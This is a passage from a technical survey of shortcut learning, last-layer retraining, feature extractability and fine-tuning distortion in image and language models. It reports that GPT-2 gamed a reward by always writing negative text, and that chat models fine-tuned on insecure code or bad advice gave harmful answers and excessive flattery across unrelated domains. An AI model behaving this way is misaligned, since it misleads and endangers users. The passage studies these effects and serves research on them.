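Reweighting the held-out data cannot help if the representation feeding the last layer lacks the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this limit with Dominoes, a family of two-part images. The top half is always a handwritten zero or one, which is the shortcut. The bottom half is the core feature and shows a seven or nine, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on each version, then used balanced data to fit a logistic regression to its representation.

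When the top digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three versions. The logistic regression could still recover the core feature with high accuracy for the digit and clothing pairs, but not for the cars and trucks. When the top digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, it could recover the core feature in all three.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked this result against an additional baseline and concluded that the networks had learned more than a trivial representation of the core feature. They also explained that blacking out the top half of the image is a poor substitute for this test, because an empty half has few white pixels, like the digit one, so the network may still be using the shortcut when it appears to be missing.

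Training can also make a feature harder to read than it was at the start. In Hermann and Lampinen (2020), *What shapes feature representations?*, networks classified images of colored, textured shapes. Before training, color was the easiest feature for a linear classifier to read from the upper layers, followed by shape and then texture. When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented color much better than shape, and when shape and texture both did, they favored shape. In one of the networks, AlexNet, the less favored feature became harder to read in some layers than before training, even though it predicted every label.

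Even a feature that predicts the label well can be hard to recover from a trained network. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones with an easy, linear feature and a hard, nonlinear one. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy feature even when it agreed only 80% of the time. A linear classifier could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better.

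These results matter for pretraining because the networks preferred features that were readable in their representations before training. Those initial representations were random in these experiments, but a pretrained network may start with the core feature already readable. Hermann and Lampinen also point out that pretraining may instead suppress a feature that a later task needs.

### Noisy labels can erode a pretrained feature

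Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, give a condition for when task training produces a representation worth retraining. Labels may be wrong, or the core feature may not fully determine them. Call the size of this randomness $\eta_{\text{core}}$, and let $\eta_{\text{spu}}$ be the corresponding randomness in the shortcut. In their two-layer linear network, the solution with the lowest training loss puts a share

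$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of its weight on the core feature and the rest on the shortcut. If the core feature is twice as noisy as the shortcut, its share is one fifth. A new last layer must then scale up the blend to recover the core signal, and this amplifies the shortcut's noise as well. They prove that when the core feature is the less noisy of the two, the squared error after retraining approaches at most $1+\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the best possible error. When it is noisier, the error can be many times the best possible.

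Waterbirds in its usual form is an easy case by this standard, because Ye and colleagues count its core noise as zero and its shortcut noise as 5%. They made it harder by flipping labels. Starting from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, they compared retraining the last layer with and without first training on the task. With no labels flipped, task training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. Task training became harmful by 6% flipped, just above the shortcut's noise level, and at 10% it lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points. On a version of CelebA with a similarly reliable shortcut, the benefit of task training shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

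Ye and colleagues' remedy extracts the main directions of variation from the pretrained representation without using the labels, freezes them, and trains a second set of features alongside them. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. They grouped images by background only, so the figures aren't comparable with those from four-group experiments.

| Share of frozen features | No labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
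|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| One quarter | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| All | 93.2% | 93.1% |

The flipped labels barely affect the frozen features. Pretraining had supplied a good representation of birds, and training on noisy labels partly replaced it with background features.

Wrong labels are also a problem for methods that give extra weight to mistakes. Ye and colleagues tested one such method, Just Train Twice, with 10% of labels flipped, and it reached only 78.6%, nine points below standard training. Wrong labels would presumably distort AFR's weights too, because the network responds to a mislabeled landbird on land much as it does to a waterbird on land.

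### Features that share coordinates

Sometimes the representation contains the core feature but mixes it with the shortcut. Suppose one coordinate is $c+s$ and another is $c-s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is the shortcut. Deleting either coordinate leaves the shortcut in the other, but adding the two cancels the shortcut. Darbinyan and colleagues found this *entanglement* in frozen image networks. It helps explain why keeping only a ResNet-50's most bird-focused coordinates recovered so little of the lost worst-group accuracy.

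A learned linear map split the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. A classifier on the bird part reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.2% on the full representation. Keeping only the 20 highest-variance directions within the bird part raised this to 81.7%, close to the 82.9% that the same kind of classifier reached with balanced backgrounds. Keeping the 20 highest-variance directions of the original representation instead gave 51.3%, as one would expect if the background accounts for much of the variance. These results suggest that this network mixed bird and background information mostly linearly, but learning the map required group labels for the whole training set.

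A linear map may not be enough on other data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a colored patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do, so the researchers had to paste patches onto malignant images to create the missing group.

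| Accuracy | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR found many more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms on benign lesions without patches. It is unclear how much of this change is related to the shortcut. The original network did no worse on malignant images with a patch than on those without, so its failures on malignant images may be due more to their scarcity, as benign images outnumbered them by more than seven to one. After DFR, the network classified both classes more accurately with a patch than without, possibly because the new layer had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

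Le and colleagues also examined individual coordinates. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, but some of the coordinates it kept responded to the lesion when no patch was present and switched to the patch when there was one. Because each coordinate has a single weight, reweighting can't keep the first behavior and drop the second. This evidence comes from activation maps of a few examples, and the researchers acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

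Whitening addresses only differences in variance and linear correlations. Holstege and colleagues found that, as with DFR, whitening significantly improved AFR only on Waterbirds. It lowered the MultiNLI result by 0.8 points for NeuronTune, which deletes coordinates that are strongly active on misclassified examples.

A model's worst-group score can improve while its representation still encodes the shortcut. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, compared DFR, group DRO and five other remedies. Within each class of Waterbirds, a linear probe could identify the background with 85.0% accuracy after standard training and 84.6% on average after the remedies. DFR doesn't change the representation, but most of the others retrained the whole network. Lu and Ji then tripled each image's deviation from its class average along the direction that separates the backgrounds, and checked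 whether the old mistakes returned when they used the original last layer. DFR and group DRO were often more robust to this change than methods designed to make a network unlearn the association, though not on every dataset.

### Someone has to know where the shortcut breaks

DFR needs held-out examples that contradict the shortcut and a person who can label them, so someone must already have identified the shortcut. AFR fits without group labels, but Qiu and colleagues still used a group-labeled validation set to choose $\gamma$ and the penalty strength. Class-balanced retraining needs no group labels, but it works well only when balancing the classes also happens to roughly balance the groups.

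None of these methods can do much without examples that break the shortcut. The skin-lesion archive had none, and pasting patches onto photographs required knowing that patches were the problem. Balancing the data for one known shortcut may also leave a network relying on another that nobody has noticed.

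## Which features language models prefer after pretraining

Last-layer retraining needs held-out examples that contradict the shortcut. Full fine-tuning can sometimes work without them if pretraining has already made the core feature easier to use than the shortcut. Much of the evidence for this comes from language models, because researchers can generate sentences with any combination of two features.

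### The ambiguous fine-tuning test

In an ambiguous fine-tuning test, researchers train a model on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it on data where the rules disagree. Since the training labels favor neither rule, the model's choice must come from its pretrained weights and how training changes them.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The linguistic features require some grammar, such as whether a sentence has an adjective or an irregular past-tense verb. The surface features need only the words, their order or their capitals, such as whether "the" comes before "a". One task pairs the form of the main verb with the presence of the word "the":

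| Use | Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
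| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

The second training sentence also has an "-ing" verb, "destroying", but it isn't the main verb. A model that uses the linguistic rule therefore has to work out the sentence's structure. The test sentences follow a different template, so memorizing the training template doesn't help.

Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels. If a model follows the linguistic rule on a fraction $q$ of the test sentences in each class, and the surface rule on the rest, the score is

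$$2q-1,$$

which is 1 for a purely linguistic model and −1 for a purely surface one.

### Representing a feature comes long before preferring it

The models were versions of RoBERTa, which, like BERT, learns by predicting hidden words. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and online books. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

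Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on unambiguous tasks with only one feature to learn. Most models did almost perfectly, even on new templates, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and one grammatical construction. The researchers conclude that the models represent most of the linguistic features early. The result shows that full fine-tuning can bring out the features, which is weaker than showing that a linear probe could read them from the frozen network.

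On the ambiguous tasks, the 12 smaller-data models mostly followed the surface rule. RoBERTa-base was the only model that followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. To measure how strong each preference was, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with ones where only the linguistic rule gave the right label.

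| Words of pretraining | Share of conflicting sentences at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already in transition with none |

Preferences also depended on the surface feature. Most models did not classify by sentence length, even without conflicting sentences, but they strongly preferred to classify by title case. When the surface feature was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic rule.

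The models in this comparison differ in more than the amount of training text. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller datasets, and RoBERTa-base's training data also included news and web pages. Only one model was trained on 30 billion words, so the size of the jump from 1 billion is uncertain.

Pretraining text that contains the answer is another possible confound. In a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) summarized earlier experiments on how models turn English statements into questions. Models trained from scratch on ambiguous examples usually learned a surface rule, while pretrained models usually learned the grammatical one. But the pretrained models had already been trained on many correctly formed questions. This confound is less of a concern for the 20 classification tasks, since ordinary text doesn't label sentences by the form of their main verb.

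RoBERTa-base's preference also has limits. Warstadt and colleagues point out that such models still use surface rules on natural language inference datasets such as MultiNLI, where the right answer depends on syntax, word meaning and world knowledge together.

### Measuring extractability

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) started from an error made by a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The model concludes that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. It does this even though probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, and 10% of the training examples with word overlap have a label other than entailment. They proposed that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how extractable each feature is after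 pretraining and how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut.

They measured extractability by description length, using the same prequential coding as in the colored-digit test. To measure it for one feature, they label examples by whether the feature is present and divide them into blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots$. A classifier $p_{k-1}$ trained on all the earlier blocks encodes the labels in block $B_k$. With $n_1$ examples in the first block,

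$$\mathrm{MDL}=n_1+\sum_{k\ge 2}\;\sum_{i\in B_k}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The first block costs one bit per label because nothing has been learned yet. After that, a label costs about 0.014 bits if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.99, one bit at 0.5, and more than one bit if the classifier is confidently wrong. The shorter a feature's description, the more extractable it is. The *relative extractability* of the core feature is

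$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{shortcut})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{core})},$$

which is above 1 when the core feature is the easier one.

Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change while they measured this, so the result reflects how quickly the model can learn the feature during full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the frozen representation might rank the features differently.

### Extractability and evidence together predict the choice

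Lovering and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of a 2, which took about 400 bits to describe. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which took 290 bits, the network ignored the shortcut once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about 398,000 bits, the network still made errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

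They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. One of the 20 datasets tested subject-verb agreement, and its shortcut was whether the nearest noun was singular or plural. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the plural verb correctly matches "teachers", and the noun just before it, "lawyer", is singular. The conflicting examples kept the singular noun but changed the verb to "wounds", which makes the sentence ungrammatical.

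For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of conflicting examples at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. This share was smaller when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The ratio of the two features' extractability usually predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone. When the core feature was clearly easier to extract, models used it even if the shortcut matched the label in every training example.

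This could explain the failure on MultiNLI, where word overlap may be easier to extract than information about who did what to whom, even though that information is decodable. Lovering and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning may never lead a model to rely on a useful feature if pretraining has left it much harder to extract than a shortcut.

The paper acknowledges that its experiment does not show that extractability causes the choice. It suggests testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature more extractable, then fine-tuning it as before. The measurement is also close to the outcome it predicts. In the language experiments, the core feature's description length came from training a model to separate conflicting examples from examples with both features, and the fine-tuned model has to make the same distinction to stop using the shortcut.

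### The same pattern under reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and receives a numerical reward for each. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether extractability also predicts the outcome of this kind of training. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews to complete. A separate model rewarded positive completions if the prompt contained the core feature and negative ones if it did not.

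The table's last column shows the share of conflicting training prompts needed for high reward on test prompts that contained only the shortcut.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Core, bits | Shortcut, bits | Relative extractability | Conflicting prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | None |
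| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Opening hyphen | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |

The ordering matches the theory's prediction, and the first and last rows swap the same two features. But the 50% in the last row probably does not mark the point where GPT-2 learned to count spaces. With that many conflicting prompts, only a quarter of the training set contains the core feature, so a model that always writes negative text earns high reward on the other three quarters. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 did this, because reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features.

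Results were mixed on prompts with only the core feature, a type of prompt that never appeared in training. Training on a larger number of conflicting prompts clearly improved these results only on the rating task. On the other tasks, the model may have learned to recognize the three kinds of training prompt separately instead of learning the core feature. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs that scored badly on prompts with neither feature. They found similar patterns with a larger GPT-2 and in a second task about toxic text, but both models are very small by current standards.

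Fine-tuning can also change a model's preferences. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning shifted models toward kinds of numerical function that were previously unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning showed signs of overfitting, while the shifts from reinforcement fine-tuning seemed to generalize better.

### Broad and narrow rules in harmful training data

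Researchers have recently studied a less controlled version of the same ambiguity in large chat models. If a developer fine-tunes a model on medical questions with harmful answers, "give harmful medical advice" and "give harmful advice" both fit the training data, but only the second implies harmful answers to questions on cooking or finance. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

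To investigate why models learn the broad rule, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) by the size of the weight change each needs and by how stable each is. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach on both measures. Gradient descent similarly favors linear classifiers with small weights. If pretraining has left a broad "harmful answer" feature that a small change can activate, a narrow rule needs a further change to restrict that feature to medicine. This is an analogy, because the theorem for linear classifiers does not cover large language models.

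Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and less broad misalignment. The largest such difference shrank as they added evaluation questions, so they found no good evidence of a narrower solution that fits equally well. Varying the schedule is only one way to search, and none of these schedules directly penalized broad behavior.

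Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely the broad behavior follows the narrow one. They fine-tuned five models under many settings and compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate in another domain, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates fell close to a line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

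where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variance across models and settings. It predicted models left out of the fit less well, with a median of 67% for unsafe answers.

In the most closely examined Qwen model, a penalty on large weights changed the slope $\beta$ by at most 0.13, and limiting updates to small add-on matrices (LoRA) had a similarly small effect. These methods reduced broad misbehavior mainly by making the model learn less of the narrow behavior. This is expected if the broad solution already needs the smaller weight change, because penalizing large weights then does not push the model toward the narrow one.

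The choice of layers mattered more. Between medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers would rise from 10% to about 26% with the first slope and 18% with the second. The choice of layers made little difference for excessive flattery, which spread almost completely to other domains.

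### Objections to a single broad rule

The broad behavior is less uniform than the phrase "general solution" suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average training question in the original model's representation. After fine-tuning, more distant questions tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models' answers showed almost no such pattern. Pretraining therefore seems to influence where the behavior spreads by determining which questions resemble one another. The correlation somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer where the relationship was strongest.

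Li and colleagues also found that changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or from code to advice, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The fine-tuned models did not all share one internal direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the training data and that the model is not adopting a general evil persona. This is evidence against one broad solution shared across datasets, but for each dataset, a broad rule could still be easier to learn than a narrow one.

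Some of the broad misbehavior may arise because fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. *Position* (2026) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on odd but harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, comparable to the 4.0% reported after training on insecure code. Zhang and colleagues found signs that both fine-tuning itself and the content of the data matter, using chemistry answers written by people. Training on the most upvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, but training on the most downvoted answers to the same questions produced more.

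Response length can also mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model no longer resisted. The original data had unintentionally worked like an ambiguous fine-tuning test, because both safety and length distinguished the two sets of answers.

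Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways. They warn that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the chosen cutoffs, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment.

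### What carries over to images

The ambiguous test also works for images. Kirichenko and colleagues effectively ran one when they trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird, and neither the bird nor the background had a decisive advantage. Hermann and Lampinen's image networks were not pretrained, but they also favored features that were easier to read at the start of training, which fits Lovering and colleagues' result.

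The amounts of evidence that were enough for language models do not apply to vision models. One hundred conflicting sentences in 10,000 were enough to turn models pretrained on only 10 million words toward the linguistic rule. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting images, which is more in both number and share, but they are not enough under standard training. This is probably in part because photographs contain more accidental detail that a model can use to memorize exceptions than generated sentences do. Warstadt and colleagues' word counts also cannot be used to estimate how many images a vision model would need.

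The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found has a direct equivalent in image classifiers, including bird classifiers. They adapted the idea from Miller and colleagues (2021), who found that image classifiers' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall along a line. Changes in regularization and training time mostly move a classifier along that line, while pretraining can move it off. Effective robustness measures how far off the line it moves. The broad misbehavior of chat models has no direct equivalent in a bird classifier, which can answer only "waterbird" or "landbird".

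Updating only the last layers to limit transfer is harder to apply to image classifiers. Mukherjee and colleagues wanted a newly learned behavior to stay in its training domain, but someone fine-tuning an image classifier usually wants its new accuracy to extend to unfamiliar images.

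## How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Full fine-tuning can make an image classifier better on familiar images but worse on unfamiliar ones. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten out-of-distribution test sets. Fine-tuning averaged about 2 points higher than probing in-distribution and 7 points lower out-of-distribution. They attribute this to *feature distortion*, in which fine-tuning changes the pretrained features more for inputs like the training data than for other inputs, and the final layer adapts to the changed features. This can happen even when the training data contain no shortcut.

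### Why only some directions change

The theory uses a network with two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates into $k$ features, and the final layer, or *head*, is a vector $v$ that combines them into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. Pretraining supplies $B$, while the head starts at zero or at random values. For the squared loss, the gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \big(v^\top Bx_i-y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top .$$

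Every term in the gradient with respect to $B$ ends in a training input $x_i^\top$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, each term gives zero when multiplied by $u$, so training never changes $Bu$, the features of $u$.

A network with one feature is enough to see the harm. Let the feature be $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, where $x_1$ might be a wing outline as it appears in photographs and $x_2$ the same outline in drawings. Pretraining has set $b_1=b_2=1$, which is correct, and the true head is 1. Every training input is a photograph, $(1,0)$, with the correct output 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

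$$\dot v=-2(vb_1-1)\,b_1,\qquad \dot b_1=-2(vb_1-1)\,v,\qquad \dot b_2=0.$$

$v^2$ and $b_1^2$ therefore change at the same rate, so $v^2-b_1^2$ stays constant. Training stops when $vb_1=1$, and these two conditions determine the final $v$ and $b_1$. For example, if the head starts at 0, then $v^2-1/v^2=-1$, which gives $v\approx0.79$.

| Starting head | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Final $b_2$ | Prediction on $(1,0)$ | Prediction on $(0,1)$ |
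|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1, from a linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks fit the photographs perfectly, but only the last predicts the drawing correctly. Starting from a poor head leads to a wrong prediction on the drawing because fine-tuning corrects the head's error partly by changing $b_1$, and $b_2$ doesn't change with it. A linear probe can change only the head, so it corrects the whole error there and reaches $v=1$. Fine-tuning from that head changes nothing, since the error is already zero. Stopping early would not fix the other two networks, because $v$ rises from 0 to 0.79 in one and falls from 3 to 2.85 in the other, never passing through 1.

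### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for any number of features. It assumes that:

- The true output is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$. The pretrained matrix $B_0$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, allowing for rotation, and the rows of each matrix are perpendicular and have length 1.
- The training inputs span a subspace $S$ with fewer than $d-k$ dimensions.
- The test inputs vary in every direction, so the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is invertible.
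- No direction that the pretrained features respond to lies entirely inside $S$.

At every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error on the test inputs then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min\big(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|\big)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and $w_\star=B_\star^\top v_\star$. The angle $\theta$ is the largest one between the directions the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. The quality of the starting head $v_0$ enters through

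$$\varphi^2=\big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|,$$

which is usually large for a random head and always large for a zero one.

The proof generalizes the conserved quantity in the example. Features outside $S$ never change, so predictions there can be right only if the head comes close to $v_\star$. But the head and the features inside $S$ change together, so by the time the head gets that close, those features have changed too, which causes errors inside $S$.

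The term $-\epsilon$ weakens the bound when the pretrained features are worse, because an error in those features can cancel the error that fine-tuning introduces. If pretraining had set $b_2$ to 1.27 in the example, fine-tuning from a zero head would have given the right answer for the drawing by luck, and the probe would have been wrong.

As the pretrained features approach perfection, the out-of-distribution error of probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, provided the training inputs span more than $k$ dimensions and are not aligned with the features in an unusual way. In-distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the training data, which a probe can't do.

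This suggests fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from the probed head (*LP-FT*). Kumar and colleagues prove that with perfect features, LP-FT has no out-of-distribution error at any point in training. But fine-tuning after the probe would only be worth doing if the features were imperfect, and for that case they could not prove an upper bound on the error, so the evidence comes from experiments.

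### Ten test sets

The experiments used six training sets and networks pretrained with CLIP or with MoCo, a self-supervised method. The shifts between training and test data varied widely. In Living-17, a network might learn the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then be tested on brown bears and polar bears. The DomainNet networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The networks for FMOW, a satellite image dataset, were trained on images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The ImageNet row averages results on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

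| Accuracy | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMOW | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, four shifted sets | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Average of the ten shifted sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
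| Average in-distribution | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The gap was largest on DomainNet, but fine-tuning also trailed there by five points on new sketches, so that result doesn't cleanly show the trade-off. Without DomainNet, the average gap is still five points. LP-FT had the best out-of-distribution accuracy on every set except Entity-30, where it trailed the probe by an amount within the margin of error.

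Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation. When they chose the learning rate and stopping point using the out-of-distribution test data, accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing, so ordinary overfitting does not account for the gap. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the representations of Living-17 images. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution images. In-distribution images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, and the theory's clean split between directions that change and directions that don't is at best a rough description of a deep network. LP-FT moved the representations much less, by 0.0011 and 0.0009 respectively.

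### When fine-tuning does better than probing

The theory predicts an advantage for probing only if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, where the shift is small because both were designed to replicate the original datasets closely. To test the effect of feature quality, Kumar and colleagues swapped in an older MoCo network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. With that network, fine-tuning reached 71% out-of-distribution accuracy on Living-17 and probing reached 66%.

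Feature quality may also explain an apparently contradictory result. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a Vision Transformer on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Linear probing had the lowest average out-of-distribution accuracy of seven methods (61%), and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). Their network was pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-21k, and their styles included infographics and quick doodles, which look little like ImageNet photographs. CLIP's pretraining data probably covered such styles better. The two experiments also used different architectures and dataset versions, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

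The STL result seems sensitive to training details. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) adapted a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10 and found that fine-tuning beat probing by at least three points on both STL and CIFAR-10.1. On DomainNet and Living-17, probing was well ahead, the same ordering that Kumar's team found.

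Their measurements also suggest that LP-FT often works by doing very little fine-tuning. They used a similarity score, which equals 1 when nothing has changed, to compare representations before and after training. After LP-FT the score was 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet, compared with 0.78 and 0.61 after ordinary fine-tuning. They had to use tiny learning rates and freeze the network's normalization settings to get acceptable results on these datasets. On CIFAR-10, where good performance required larger changes, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate on corrupted images, scoring 74% on a standard set of corruptions against 69% for LP-FT.

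### Simplicity bias remains

A network can keep its pretrained features intact and still rely on a shortcut among them. Trivedi and colleagues tested this with images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph and a handwritten digit, with each class paired with a particular digit. The photograph determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. For the out-of-distribution test, they took the photographs from STL and either kept the pairing or chose the digits at random.

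| Accuracy with random digits | 95% agreement | 99% agreement | 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Linear probe | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

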